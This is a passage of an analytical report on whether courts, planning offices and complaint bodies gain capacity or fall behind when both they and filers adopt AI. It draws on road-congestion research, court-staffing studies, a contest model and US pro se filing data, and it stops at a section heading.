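# When both sides adopt AI: do courts, patent offices, content moderators and auditors gain ground or just run faster?

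## How to tell whether an overseer is gaining ground

Courts, patent offices, online platforms, auditors and complaint bodies spend much of their time checking what others submit or publish. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, many have adopted AI to do this work faster. The people and firms they deal with have the same technology and use it to submit and publish more.

In English town planning, the same office encounters both uses of AI. Homeowners who want to build an extension often need permission from the local council, and neighbours may object. Objector, a service that opened at the end of 2025, sells AI-written objections for £45, according to *What impact is AI having on planning systems?* (Duck, 2026). Its software scans a planning application, ranks the possible grounds for objection by impact, and writes the letter and a speech for the planning committee, according to a Guardian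 description quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Solve for the NIMBY equilibrium?* (2025). The Kent couple who designed it estimated that they had spent hundreds of hours objecting.

On the council's side is PlanAssist, a tool that Google DeepMind developed with the UK government. *Speeding up planning decisions with AI* (Larter and Thacker, 2026) reports that PlanAssist saves up to 58% of the time officers need to assess a householder application, such as one for an extension or conservatory. The tool also summarises neighbours' letters, according to *Unlocking UK house-building with AI-accelerated planning* (Larter and Thacker, 2026). Mike Kiely, who chairs the Planning Officers Society, warned the London Assembly of a "battle of the AI bots" (*AI planning tool had 'personality' bent on rejecting applications*, Osley, 2026). Does the council get through its work faster, or does it just handle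 more paper without getting ahead?

The same question arises for any overseer, meaning an institution or system that must check, judge or filter what others submit. Examples include a court and an AI system that monitors another AI system. The other side is everyone whose submissions or conduct the overseer has to deal with, whether or not they act in bad faith. It includes spammers as well as neighbours worried about losing daylight.

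A rise in filings is not in itself a loss, either. Residents who object or complain are checking the council, just as the council checks what people build. *The government wants local authorities to embrace AI* (Lord, 2025) explains that English law lets everyone comment before a council adopts a planning document and requires the council to collate, understand and summarise the comments. Applicants have long had professional consultants while residents had none, and Duck argues that AI has narrowed that gap. Lauren Andres, a planning professor at University College London, is less sure, and told the London Assembly that AI could favour people with better access to it and more skill in using it. Either way, an office may fall behind in a year when more people with a good case get a hearing. The measures below cover only whether the office keeps up, not whether the public gains.

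### Workload, capacity and the ratio between them

An overseer that only counts submissions can miss growth in its workload, because submissions may also be getting longer. *AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技, relays two British figures from the Guardian that illustrate this. Transport for London received 4,769 freedom-of-information requests in 2025–26, only 5% above the previous peak. An organisation of local-government lawyers said most complaints were ten times their former length, with one running to about 200 pages. These figures come from different bodies, so multiplying them would not give a valid estimate of how much any one body's workload grew.

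Workload is the number of submissions multiplied by the work each one takes. Page counts are a poor measure of that work, because a letter ten times as long does not take an officer ten times as long to handle, but padding still adds some work. Longwall's *How AI is slowing down the planning system* describes one resident who sent more than 500 emails, all apparently AI-generated, objecting to a single application for new homes in the Midlands. They included a 160-page report on the applicant's 35-page transport statement. Officers give a point the same weight whether it arrives once or dozens of times, but they have to read and record every copy.

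An overseer's workload depends partly on the effort needed to check whether one submission is sound. AI can increase that effort even when submissions get no longer, because fluent prose is no longer a sign that the writer knows the subject. Kiely asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot for an objection to a neighbour's new house, and both produced four or five pages that sounded good and were, in his words, "complete rubbish". Planning staff have to check each such objection to find that out.

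Capacity is the workload an overseer can handle in a period at a constant standard of quality. The condition about quality is essential, because any office can double its output overnight by reading half of each letter. Dividing the growth in capacity by the growth in workload gives the net capacity ratio:

net capacity ratio = growth in capacity ÷ growth in workload

Both growth figures are multiples, so a 40% rise is written as 1.40. The overseer gains ground if the ratio is above 1, only runs faster if it is 1, and falls behind if it is below 1.

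A hypothetical complaints office receives 1,000 submissions a month, each needing an hour of work, and has exactly 1,000 staff hours. When complainants start using AI, filings rise 30% and each takes 20% more work, so the workload grows by a factor of 1.30 × 1.20 = 1.56. The office also buys AI, which makes its staff 40% more productive. Its ratio of capacity to workload falls from 1 to 1.40/1.56, or about 0.90.

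| Per month | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions received | 1,000 | 1,300 |
| Hours of work in each, at the old pace | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Workload, in those hours | 1,000 | 1,560 |
| Capacity, in those hours | 1,000 | 1,400 |
| Submissions closed | 1,000 | 1,167 |
| Added to the pile | 0 | 133 |

The hours have to be measured at the old pace, because capacity already includes the speed-up and it would otherwise be counted twice. The office now closes 17% more cases than before but falls behind by 133 a month. A manager who compared the 40% gain in productivity with the 30% rise in filings would have forecast a shrinking backlog. The office needed a 56% gain to keep up.

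Hours per submission are harder to obtain than counts, so the evidence usually starts with two cruder figures. The clearance rate is the number of cases closed in a period divided by the number received. *CourTools Measure 2* (2023), an American guide to court statistics from the National Center for State Courts, gives the example of a court with 1,083 incoming cases and 913 outgoing ones, a rate of 84%. In the guide's illustration, a steady 95% adds nearly 100 pending cases over a year. A court can record its best rate in five years, at 98%, and still finish with more pending cases than it had at the start. The Texas Office of Court Administration's *Clearance Rates Defined* (2025) rightly calls the rate "only one of several measures". A rate of 100% may mean that AI doubled the court's capacity while filings also doubled, or that neither changed.

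The other figure is the backlog, meaning submissions received and not yet decided. (The Council of Europe uses the word only for cases that have exceeded a set timeframe, so figures from different places may not be comparable.) A backlog adds up past shortfalls, and it can grow faster than filings do. Claims to Britain's Employment Tribunals, where workers sue employers, rose 39% in a year while the backlog of individual claims rose 55% to 64,000, according to Scottish Legal News' *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims*. Judges there say that AI is adding to both the volume and the complexity of submissions, which may well be true, but the gap between 39% and 55% doesn't prove it. A 55% rise to 64,000 implies a backlog of about 41,000 a year earlier, so the tribunals received about 23,000 more claims than they closed, which could happen even if claims were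 no harder than before. Court Tech Bulletin's *Why I hate pending case statistics* (2021) recommends converting backlog figures into the number of people and the amount of time needed to clear them, which requires estimating how much work each case involves.

### Offices close to full load

The same net capacity ratio can be a minor problem or a disaster, depending on how much spare capacity an office starts with. If the hypothetical complaints office had started with a fifth of its capacity idle, it would have ended with about a tenth idle and no growing backlog.

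Queueing theory makes the point sharper. Its simplest model has a single desk, submissions that arrive at random and handling times that vary at random. If the desk can handle C submissions a day and A arrive, with A smaller than C, the average time a submission spends in the system, waiting and handling together, is

T = 1 / (C − A) days.

If an overseer can handle 100 submissions a day and 90 arrive, the average time a submission spends in the system, T, is a tenth of a day. If arrivals rise by 10%, to 99, T becomes a full day. The average number of submissions in the system, which is arrivals multiplied by T, rises from 9 to 99. If arrivals start at 50 a day instead, the same 10% rise lengthens T by only 11%, although the net capacity ratio is 0.91 in both cases. At 100 arrivals a day or more, there is no stable average, and the backlog keeps growing.

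The effect also works in the overseer's favour. The UK housing ministry wants to halve the time for householder decisions from eight weeks to four (MHCLG, *Using AI to support planning decisions*, 2026). In the model, a desk with 90 arrivals and a capacity of 100 halves its average time by raising capacity just 10%, to 110. A large fall in waiting times is therefore weak evidence of a large gain in capacity, and a fairly small rise in objections could undo it. Real planning departments are not single desks. Part of the eight weeks is for consulting neighbours, which does not shrink when officers work faster, and staff under pressure work late or cut corners. The formula shows roughly how waiting times respond to workload and capacity, but it should not be used as a forecast.

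### The steps left to people

Capacity usually rises by less than a demonstration of the tool suggests, because AI speeds up some steps of a job and leaves others as they were. If it makes a share f of the work s times as fast, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The denominator is the new time as a fraction of the old, which is the time for the work AI doesn't affect plus the reduced time for the work it speeds up. Speeding up half the work fivefold makes the whole job 1/(0.5 + 0.1), or 1.67, times as fast. If AI did that half instantly, the whole job would still be only twice as fast.

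In a Cambridge trial, University of Liverpool researchers ran PlanAI, a tool they built to summarise responses to planning consultations, alongside human planners on three live consultations. Cambridge City Council's *Harnessing the power of AI to transform planning consultations* (2025) reports that the planners took over 60 hours to log and summarise 320 submissions. Writing the summaries took 18.5 of those hours, and PlanAI did that part in 16 minutes, about 70 times as fast. By the formula, the whole job becomes about 1.4 times as fast. Even a tool that summarised instantly would barely have improved on that, because logging took most of the time. Planners will also still read each submission when they respond to it. That reading is not included in the 60 hours, and longer submissions will make it take longer.

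The formula's result for PlanAssist depends heavily on a statistic that its sources state differently. MHCLG describes householder applications as around 70% of a planning officer's workload, whereas Larter and Thacker call them nearly 70% of applications. A 58% cut in time makes a task about 2.4 times as fast. If householder cases take 70% of officers' hours, and the 58% saving covers all of that time, the department as a whole works 1.68 times as fast. If they are 70% of applications but take, say, only 40% of the hours, because a conservatory is simpler than a housing estate, the department works 1.30 times as fast. If workload grows by a factor of 1.56, as in the invented office, the first department gains ground and the second falls behind.

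Both calculations are generous. Osley reports the government's 58% as a saving on "key tasks", which may not make up the whole assessment. Camden, one of the three councils in the trial, said in reply to an information request in October 2026 that its officers had not used the tool on any live application. The council had supplied about 100 recently decided applications to help develop it.

Some of the human steps are deliberate. MHCLG promises that a planning officer will always take part in the decision, and Larter and Thacker write that officers review every line the tool generates. This review is new work, so the time it takes should count when calculating the overall speedup. If AI does half the job five times as fast but checking its output takes a tenth of the original time, the speedup drops from 1.67 times to 1.43 times. Removing the check would restore the speed, but nobody would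 be left to notice the tool's mistakes.

### Where the extra workload comes from

An overseer's workload can grow because of a cost shock, induced demand or a contest. Researchers studied induced demand and contests long before generative AI, in work on roads, courtrooms and rivalries. All three causes can happen at once, but each has different observable effects.

A cost shock is a fall in the time or money the other side needs to submit something, and it raises workload whatever the overseer does. With Objector, for example, work that had taken one couple hundreds of hours takes a few minutes and £45. If a cost shock is causing an increase in filings, the increase should start when the writing tools spread, even at offices that have not adopted AI or become faster. It should be largest among people who had been held back by the writing.

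In many places, the timing of the rise in filings is consistent with AI being a cause. The researcher Chris Schmitz examined 84 possible instances of what he calls "agentic flooding" in 11 jurisdictions. *Агенти штучного інтелекту завалюють державні служби своїми запитами* (Сизов, 2026) reports that filings in most of them were roughly flat until 2022 and then rose at an increasing rate. It would be odd if so many unrelated services had all become more attractive at the same time for separate reasons. Still, Schmitz does not claim to have shown that AI caused the rise, and because he collected only suspected floods, we can't tell from his data how many services had none.

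Induced demand is extra use of a service that arises because the service became faster or larger, so the overseer improves first and filings rise afterward. Faster decisions would probably induce demand in English planning. The president of the Royal Institute of British Architects, whom MHCLG quotes, cites research in which 80% of practices reported significant delays from planning backlogs and over 10% had abandoned projects. Some of those projects would presumably return if decisions took four weeks. Councils may also create demand themselves. Lord hopes that cheaper summaries will let them consult the public more often, and each extra consultation brings in more letters.

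PlanAssist's staggered rollout offers a decent test of whether faster decisions attract more applications. Trials began in May 2026, according to the UK government's *AI tool to slash planning decision times* (2026). Osley reports that the tool will go to 15 councils next and that the government will offer it to every council in England by the end of 2027. Residents everywhere can buy the same £45 letter, so a cost shock should affect early and late adopters alike. If applications rise more where PlanAssist arrived first, and most where waits fell furthest, induced demand is a likelier explanation than a cost shock. The comparison would be imperfect because the first three councils volunteered and may already have had unusually heavy demand.

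A contest is a rivalry in which each side's chance of winning depends on its effort relative to its opponent's. Its sign is escalation within a dispute, where one party writes more because the other did, while matters that nobody opposes stay short. In planning, the rivals are mostly the applicant and the objectors, and the council judges between them. A platform that filters spam, by contrast, is itself one of the rivals. Duck now advises surveyors to treat AI-generated objection campaigns as a risk when they prepare an application. On the developers' side, a consultant told the London Assembly that his firm had built a "virtual planning committee" for every local authority, so clients can test schemes on simulated councillors.

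The effect of sending more objections depends on who decides the application. Officers are supposed to give repetition no weight, but Duck observes that the number of objections carries political weight with elected councillors even when the arguments are thin. If rivalry is driving the volume, objections should be more concentrated on applications that go to a committee of councillors than on those an officer decides alone.

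The distinction matters because the remedies differ. An overseer can respond to a cost shock by restoring some friction through fees, limits, identity checks and other hurdles to submission. Some British bodies already cap the length of complaints or require a fixed template. Friction also deters sincere people, and fees deter those who are poor most. In a contest, limiting both sides can save everyone effort without changing who wins. Induced demand may need no remedy if the new users are people whom delays used to keep out.

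### Quality

Institutions report what they can count, such as cases closed, posts removed or applications decided. None of those numbers measures quality, and a few include cases that have not been decided. In an example from a National Center for State Courts guide, 92 of the 913 outgoing cases were counted because the court had placed them on inactive status. Courts can have good reasons to shelve a case, but a court under pressure could shelve more of them to raise its clearance rate, the ratio of outgoing to incoming cases. The increase would last only until the cases were reactivated, when the guide counts them as incoming.

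With AI, a planning department could also clear its backlog quickly and report a high clearance rate while wrongly refusing people permission to build. Kiely told the London Assembly about a system built by one unnamed bidder for the government's planning contract. It had processed three or four applications, and he thought it had come to routinely find a problem and treat it as grounds for refusal. He did not suggest that this was PlanAssist, and three or four applications are very little evidence.

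In the Cambridge trial, the project team found no noticeable difference in quality between PlanAI's summaries and the planners' own. That is useful evidence, but the team was judging its own tool, and a good summary doesn't guarantee a good decision. Stronger evidence would come from having a second officer decide a random sample of cases without seeing the first result, both before and after the tool is introduced. The share of decisions overturned on appeal is easier to collect but also easier to misread, because AI makes appeals easier to write too. More appeals, including weak ones, would change that share even if the original decisions were as good as before.

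## Roads, courtrooms and contests: the evidence from before generative AI

Like a planning office, a road has limited capacity, and drivers queue when too many want to use it at once. In 1962 the economist Anthony Downs proposed that on urban commuter expressways "peak-hour traffic congestion rises to meet maximum capacity". If Downs was right, widening a busy motorway brings more traffic and leaves the queues as long as before. Researchers have since tested this on hundreds of cities, and others have tested a similar idea on courts that cut their delays or appointed more judges. Contests are harder to measure, but a simple model of them gives definite predictions about who gains when writing takes less effort.

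### Traffic on new roads

Duranton and Turner (2011), in *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion*, compared 228 American metropolitan areas in 1983, 1993 and 2003. They used federal records of the length, number of lanes and traffic for each stretch of interstate highway. They measured capacity in lane kilometres (length times number of lanes) and workload in vehicle kilometres (the total distance vehicles travel on those roads). They wanted to know the elasticity of traffic to road space, which is the percentage by which traffic rises when lane kilometres rise by 1%.

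An elasticity translates directly into the net capacity ratio. Suppose capacity grows by a factor g and attracts enough new use to raise workload by a factor g^ε, where ε is the elasticity. Then

net capacity ratio = g^(1 − ε).

A 10% expansion gives a ratio of 1.05 if the elasticity is 0.5, exactly 1 if it is 1, and 0.95 if it is 1.5.

Cities with more road have more traffic, but that doesn't prove that roads create traffic. Governments may build where they expect traffic to grow, which would exaggerate the effect of roads, and they may also build to prop up declining cities, which would hide part of it. Duranton and Turner estimated the elasticity in three ways. The first compared cities with one another, after allowing for population and geography, and gave 0.86. The second compared each city's change in traffic with its change in road space over ten years, which removes the influence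 of fixed features such as climate, and gave 1.00.

Their preferred estimate, 1.03, relies on old maps showing the routes of exploring expeditions between 1835 and 1850, the railways of 1898 and a 1947 plan for the interstate network. Explorers looked for easy ground and later engineers often built on it, so cities along these routes tend to have more interstate highway today. The explorers weren't planning for modern commuters, so modern traffic can't have caused the differences in road space that the old maps predict. Statisticians call such a predictor an instrumental variable. The method still depends on allowing for population, because old routes also led to places that became big cities.

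The estimate of 1.03 has a standard error of 0.11, so values from about 0.8 to 1.25 are compatible with the data. The explorers' routes alone give 0.75, and the 1947 plan alone gives 1.10. The result is persuasive because methods with different weaknesses give such similar estimates. For major city roads other than interstates, the old maps were poor predictors, and simple comparisons between cities gave lower figures of 0.67 to 0.89.

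Duranton and Turner traced the new traffic to four sources. Residents driving more accounted for 9 to 39% of it, trucks for 19 to 29%, people moving to the city for 5 to 21%, and diversion from other roads for 10% at most. Most of the extra kilometres were therefore new to the city. If drivers had switched from other streets, those streets would have become emptier and the city as a whole would have gained. Anyone studying a surge of complaints at one public body similarly needs to know whether people have moved their complaints from another body or are complaining for the first time.

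Even so, new roads explain little of the growth in American traffic between 1983 and 2003. In the average metropolitan area, interstate lane kilometres rose 12% over those years, while interstate traffic more than doubled. With an elasticity of 1.03, the additional road accounts for traffic growth of about 13%. Population rose by about a quarter, and people had other reasons to drive more. Similarly, if an office gets faster and its filings then double, the speed may not have caused the doubling.

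The law also implies that persuading some drivers to take the bus should not relieve a road, because the space they leave should attract other drivers. Duranton and Turner tested this and found no evidence that a larger bus fleet reduced traffic on the interstates. By the same reasoning, if a court sends small disputes to mediation, other disputes may take their place.

### Faster traffic on wider roads

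European results are broadly similar. Garcia-López, Pasidis and Viladecans-Marsal (2021), in *Congestion in highways when tolls and railroads matter*, studied 545 cities from 1985 to 2005, using Roman roads in place of American explorers' routes. They estimated an elasticity of about 1.2, close to the 1.24 that Hsu and Zhang had found for Japan. But the estimate is imprecise, and they acknowledge that it is not statistically different from 1 or, in most versions, from 0.7. Unlike Duranton and Turner, they found that expanding public transport reduces congestion.

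All of these studies measured traffic volume because speed records were unavailable for so many cities over so long a period. Volume is a poor guide to what drivers experience. *Do highway widenings reduce congestion?* (Ossokina, Van Ommeren and Van Mourik, 2023) used detailed data from detector loops on Dutch highways and found that drivers saved substantial time in the six years after a widening, even though traffic grew strongly. In an earlier version, summarised by the Tinbergen Institute (2020), speeds on widened stretches rose 25% while traffic flow rose 30%. The benefits of those six years alone covered 40% of the cost.

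In theory, some of the gain should last. New drivers come because the road has become faster, so if enough came to make it as slow as before, the newcomers would have no reason to be there. Extra use can cancel the whole gain only if very many people were on the verge of driving at the old speed, or if something else raises demand, such as people moving to the area. Anas (2024), in *“Downs's Law” under the lens of theory*, proved for several models of a city that added road capacity lowers congestion even in the long run, after allowing for induced travel and population growth.

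*Highway traffic in Britain* (Garcia-López, Gómez-Hernández and Sanchis-Guarner, 2024) applied that theory to British data from 2001 to 2020. Traffic grew more than in proportion to road space, while population and employment grew less than in proportion. The paper concluded that driving was no more costly than before the roads expanded. This is weaker evidence than the Dutch study because the conclusion comes from the model, not from measured speeds. The conclusion is also hard to reconcile with the paper's traffic figures, which imply more vehicles per lane.

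The Dutch and American results can both be right. A widening may remove a bottleneck and speed up that stretch for six years, while traffic across the whole city catches up with the added capacity over decades. For an office buying AI, six years of shorter queues would be well worth having, since it will probably replace the software sooner. The additional trips have value too. If a complaints body handles 30% more complaints with the same waiting time, it has only run faster as measured by the net capacity ratio, but 30% more people have received an answer.

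### Tolls

Tolls appear to protect much of the gain from widening roads. Of the 545 cities in the European study, 285 had no highway tolls in 2005 and 77 charged on every highway. A 1% increase in lane kilometres brought 1.9% more traffic in cities without tolls, but only 0.3% more where every highway had a toll. By the formula above, a 10% expansion gives a net capacity ratio of 0.92 without tolls and 1.07 with tolls on every highway. Once a city charges on more than 56% of its highways, traffic grows by a smaller percentage than lane kilometres (an elasticity below 1).

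One likely reason is that a toll makes time a smaller part of what a trip costs. Suppose a trip takes €10 worth of a driver's time and widening the road cuts that by a fifth. The trip becomes 20% cheaper on a free road but only 10% cheaper on a road with a €10 toll, so fewer additional people find it worth making on the toll road. Filing fees could work similarly, because a faster decision reduces the total burden of filing by a smaller share for someone who also has to pay a fee.

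The size of the effect is very uncertain. The gap of 1.6 between the two elasticities has a standard error of about 0.8, so the true gap could be close to zero or as large as 3. Governments also charged most of these tolls to pay for construction, not to manage traffic, and may have placed them on roads that differed in other ways. Garcia-López and colleagues advise reading the result with caution.

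Bernardo, Fageda and Flores Fillol (2020) compared urban tolls with low-emission zones, which restrict the more polluting cars, in European cities from 2008 to 2019. Tolls reduced congestion more. Cities that introduce tolls usually improve public transport as well, which may explain part of the difference. They also suggest that drivers respond to a low-emission zone by buying cleaner cars, after which they can drive as much as before. A council that requires complaints to follow a template could have a similar problem, because the template deters people who struggle with forms but AI can fill it in within seconds.

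In January 2025, New York began charging drivers to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street, without having widened the roads there. The results can therefore show how much a price reduces traffic, but not how much of any added capacity a price would preserve.

### Shorter delays and more judges

Courts ration their time partly by making people wait. In 1989 the American law professor George Priest, building on Richard Posner's 1972 work, argued that shortening delays would therefore increase demand for litigation and might leave the delays almost as long as before.

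For example, suppose a plaintiff expects to win $20,000 and must spend $17,500 upfront to sue. If the plaintiff values money 5% less for each year of delay, a three-year wait reduces the value of the award to about $17,100, and suing isn't worthwhile. With a one-year wait, the award is worth about $19,000, and the plaintiff sues. Shorter delays may also make existing plaintiffs less willing to accept a low settlement. If more of them hold out for a trial, the court's workload could rise a great deal even with few additional suits, because a trial takes far more of a judge's time than a settlement.

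Spurr (2000), in *The duration of personal injury litigation*, tested the argument on a court that had introduced a programme to reduce delays. Cases reached a settlement or verdict sooner. Spurr found strong evidence that the number of cases filed each year had risen, but no evidence that a larger share went to trial. The faster court seems to have attracted more cases, but not enough to cancel out the improvement over the years he studied. This is evidence from only one court, but the Dutch roads showed the same pattern of more use alongside shorter waits.

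Appointing judges looks like the courtroom equivalent of adding lanes to a road. Engel (2020), in *Manna from Heaven for Judges*, describes a dispute between scholars who want more judges and those who blame clogged courts on mismanagement, outdated procedures and passive judges. Evidence from Israel supports those who doubt that more judges would help. Beenstock and Haitovsky (2004), in *Does the appointment of judges increase the output of the judiciary?*, followed Israeli courts over time and found that the number of cases completed did not depend on the number of judges. Individual judges completed more cases when they had more on their lists, and fewer when new colleagues arrived.

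An earlier article by Beenstock, *The productivity of judges in the courts of Israel* (2001), found that output per judge fell in proportion to the rise in the number of judges. If ten judges each close 300 cases a year, the court closes 3,000. With an eleventh judge, these findings imply that the court would still close 3,000, or about 273 per judge. Beenstock calls the underlying idea "pressure induces productivity".

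Such figures could mislead if governments send extra judges to courts that are already in trouble. Dimitrova-Grajzl, Grajzl and colleagues (2012) tried to correct for this in their study of Slovenian courts, *Court output, judicial staffing, and the demand for court services*, by controlling for lasting differences between courts and using instrumental variables. They too found that staffing had no effect on total output. Judges resolved more cases when more came in.

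In Israel and Slovenia, the total number of cases closed did not rise when judges were added. The studies suggest that judges adjust their effort to the number of cases in front of them. This differs from induced demand, in which the added judges would close more cases and new lawsuits would then refill the queue.

There are two other possible explanations. In a court with little backlog, the number of cases closed will follow the number filed regardless of how many judges sit there, because the court has few other cases to close. This explanation is weak for courts with long queues. Judges with shorter lists may also have given each case more care, in which case capacity, measured at constant quality, would have grown even though the number of closed cases did not. Closure counts can't be used to tell whether judges worked less or spent more time on each case.

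How far these findings apply to AI is uncertain. A new judge takes cases off existing judges' lists, whereas a research or drafting tool shortens the work on each case but leaves the lists the same length. Judges with the tool therefore remain under pressure to get through their lists, at least until the backlog shrinks, so a tool is more likely than a new judge to raise output. But some of the time saved will probably still go into more careful work or a less exhausting day, and neither would appear in the clearance rate.

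### A contest in pages

In a lawsuit, the people submitting work to the court are trying to beat each other, an important feature that the evidence on roads and added judges leaves out. The economist Gordon Tullock's contest model captures this rivalry in a few lines of algebra.

Two sides compete for a prize worth V. Side 1 writes x1 pages at a cost of c1 each, and side 2 writes x2 pages at c2 each. Each side's chance of winning is its share of all the pages, so side 1 wins with probability x1/(x1 + x2). Its expected gain is

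V·x1/(x1 + x2) − c1·x1.

Side 1 should keep writing until another page adds no more to its expected winnings than the page costs. Side 2 should do the same. Setting the benefit of the last page equal to its cost gives

V·x2/(x1 + x2)² = c1 and V·x1/(x1 + x2)² = c2.

Dividing one equation by the other shows that c1·x1 = c2·x2. Both sides therefore spend the same amount of money, even if one of them writes far more cheaply. Substituting this back gives the number of pages and the chance of winning for side 1:

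x1 = V·c2/(c1 + c2)² and chance = c2/(c1 + c2).

Suppose the prize is 8,000 and each page costs 100, and AI then cuts that cost to 10 for one side or both.

| Cost per page | Pages from side 1 | Pages from side 2 | Spending by each side | Side 1's chance | Pages the judge must read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 for both | 20 | 20 | 2,000 | 50% | 40 |
| 10 for side 1, 100 for side 2 | 66 | 7 | 661 | 91% | 73 |
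| 10 for both | 200 | 200 | 2,000 | 50% | 400 |

When both sides get AI, they spend what they spent before and have the same chance of winning, but the judge has ten times as much to read. The judge would need AI that made reading ten times as fast just to keep up. Since AI tools speed up only some parts of a judge's work, the judge would probably fall behind.

When only one side has AI, its chance of winning rises to about 91%. The judge's reading grows only from 40 pages to 73, because the other side gives up on matching its opponent and cuts its own submission from 20 pages to 7. The large increase comes when the second side adopts AI too. That side has a strong incentive to adopt, since its expected winnings exceed its spending by 2,000 with AI and by only 66 without it. An overseer that judges by its workload after only the first side has adopted AI could badly underestimate the later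 increase.

A page limit works surprisingly well in this model, both saving the judge's time and protecting a party without AI. With a cap of 20 pages a side and AI on both sides, each side spends 200 instead of 2,000, the chances stay even, and the judge reads 40 pages. If only side 1 has AI, it would like to write more than 20 pages but can't. Side 2's best response to 20 pages, at 100 a page, is also 20, so the chances return to 50%.

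### Where the model fails

The 91% figure depends heavily on the assumption that judges decide cases by counting pages, which no judge does. Suppose instead that extra length has sharply diminishing returns, so that each side's chance depends on its pages raised to the power 0.2. Writing ten times as much then makes a side's case only about 1.6 times as strong, and if only one side has AI, its chance of winning falls from 91% to 61%.

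Another way to make merit matter more than length is to count one side's pages nine times as much as the other's because its case is better. With equal costs, that side wins 90% of the time whether pages cost 100 or 10. Both sides also write less, at 7.2 pages each instead of 20, because extra effort is unlikely to change the result. But if AI makes writing ten times cheaper for both, they write 72 pages each. With diminishing returns, the number of pages also rises tenfold, from 4 each to 40. Greater attention to merit reduces the amount of writing and makes the outcome fairer, but in these versions of the model a fall in costs still multiplies the judge's reading.

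If a judge reads only 20 pages from each side and the parties know it, they gain nothing by writing more, so the effect is the same as a formal limit. This works only if the judge can safely ignore the rest. A planning officer who has to record every objection can't do that, and neither can a judge who might miss the one decisive argument on page 150. If the reader relies on an AI summary instead, the parties have less reason to write at length, but they have a reason to write whatever the summariser is likely to pick up.

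The model also leaves out the work of checking what AI has written and reading what the opponent has sent. Both make long submissions cost the parties more than the price of generating the text, so a tenfold fall in the cost of a page is an extreme case. The model also assumes that a dispute already exists. When both sides' costs fall together, each side's expected gain from fighting stays at 2,000, so cheaper pages give them no additional reason to go to court. More cases appear if AI causes a cost shock by making it cheaper to start one, for instance by letting someone who can't afford a lawyer draft a valid claim.

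Finally, the judge in this model only reads. An overseer can also be one of the rivals, as an email filter is against spammers, and then its improvements change how much effort the other side has to make.

### What to expect in the cases since 2022

Induced demand should be strongest where access is free and long waits had put many people off. Patent offices charge applicants, so faster examination should increase applications by a smaller proportion than faster answers from a free complaints service would increase complaints. Where litigants took up AI before judges did, as in the US federal courts, induced demand can't explain a rise in filings unless the courts had become faster for some other reason. Even where induced demand is strong, waits should shorten for a while, as they did on the Dutch roads and in Spurr's court.

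The studies of judges suggest that offices will close more cases after a sudden rise in filings, even without AI, because staff get through more under pressure. They also suggest that an office with new tools and a steady flow of cases may close no more than before. Anyone judging AI by the number of closed cases could therefore credit it with an increase it didn't cause, or overlook that it had given staff time to be careful.

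A contest should make submissions longer before it makes them more numerous. Length should grow most in disputes where the stakes are high and the sides are evenly matched, and it should grow faster when the slower side adopts AI. A strict page limit should prevent this growth.

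## US federal courts: litigants adopt AI first

Americans have had the right to sue in federal court without a lawyer, known as filing pro se, since 1789. For two decades, about one civil case in nine was pro se. The number has risen steeply since 2023. Judges have been much slower than litigants to take up AI, so federal courts come close to showing what happens when only litigants adopt it.

### Two decades at about 11%

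In *(Un)Changing Rates of Pro Se Litigation in Federal Court*, Gough and Taylor Poppe (2020) examined federal civil cases from 1999 to 2018. Excluding prisoners' petitions, which follow separate rules, the pro se share stayed near 11%, even during the Great Recession and the wave of lawsuits over the Affordable Care Act.

The most likely reason is that suing without a lawyer was too hard for most people. A plaintiff must show that the case belongs in federal rather than state court and set out facts that make the claim plausible, or the judge can dismiss it at the defendant's request. Filing costs $405, about double the median fee in state courts, although people who can't afford it may ask for a waiver. Judges have to read pro se filings generously and overlook technical defects, so these cases also take an unusual amount of the court's attention.

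If the difficulty of drafting kept people from filing lawsuits, a chatbot that drafts for almost nothing should bring in more cases.

### The rise after 2022

*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) uses records of more than 4.5 million non-prisoner civil cases from fiscal 2005 onward (the federal fiscal year ends on 30 September). The pro se (self-represented) share was still 11.4% in fiscal 2023, then rose to 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025. Pro se filings averaged 23,210 a year up to 2022, then rose to 27,370 in 2023, 31,478 in 2024 and 41,490 in 2025.

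The official totals, by contrast, show a decline in 2025. U.S. Courts counted 39,408 pro se civil filings in 2023 and 54,675 in 2024, and its *U.S. District Courts–Civil Pro Se and Non-Pro Se Filings, by District* gives 41,788 for fiscal 2025. Shah and Levy left out the Northern District of Florida, where an organised mass filing produced 196,000 pro se cases in fiscal 2020 alone, over 1,400 times the district's usual number. Leaving it out is reasonable because a single mass dispute would otherwise obscure the national trend, but doing so removes only 298 cases in 2025.

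Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, analysed about 2.8 million filings and measured the share in which the plaintiff had no lawyer. That share was 11.33% before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and 16.94% after it, reaching 22.3% in the last quarter of fiscal 2025. Reports that the share has "doubled" compare that one quarter with the average before the release.

Cohen-Sasson tested the timing with an interrupted time series, which fits a line to the quarters before a known date, then estimates how far the later quarters jump from that line and how much their slope differs. The jump was 1.1 percentage points, small enough to be chance. But the share then grew about 0.73 points more per quarter than before, and by the end of the data it was about eight points above the old trend. Allowing for the pandemic made almost no difference. A gradual change is to be expected as people learn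 to use a new tool, but any other cause that built up over the same three years would look similar.

Some of the rise reflects a change in which cases people bring and where. The raw odds that a case had a pro se plaintiff rose by about 60%, but the increase was 36% after Cohen-Sasson controlled for district and case type.

Total filings rose only 2.9% in Cohen-Sasson's data, from an average of 36,697 a quarter to 37,765. Pro se plaintiffs filed 54.7% more cases (6,423 a quarter, up from 4,152), but represented filings, which are far more numerous, fell 3.2%, from 31,654 to 30,637. Some people may have dropped their lawyers and filed alone, but that can't explain all of the pro se rise, which is more than twice the fall in represented filings. In civil rights cases, both pro se and represented filings rose.

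Shah and Levy found a larger increase in total filings, 14.4%, because they compared fiscal 2025 alone with the average since 2005. The official counts they used also cover about 250,000 cases a year, compared with about 150,000 in Cohen-Sasson's data, which include only original filings. In the official counts, represented filings in 2025 were about 7% above the long-run average.

### How much of the rise is due to AI?

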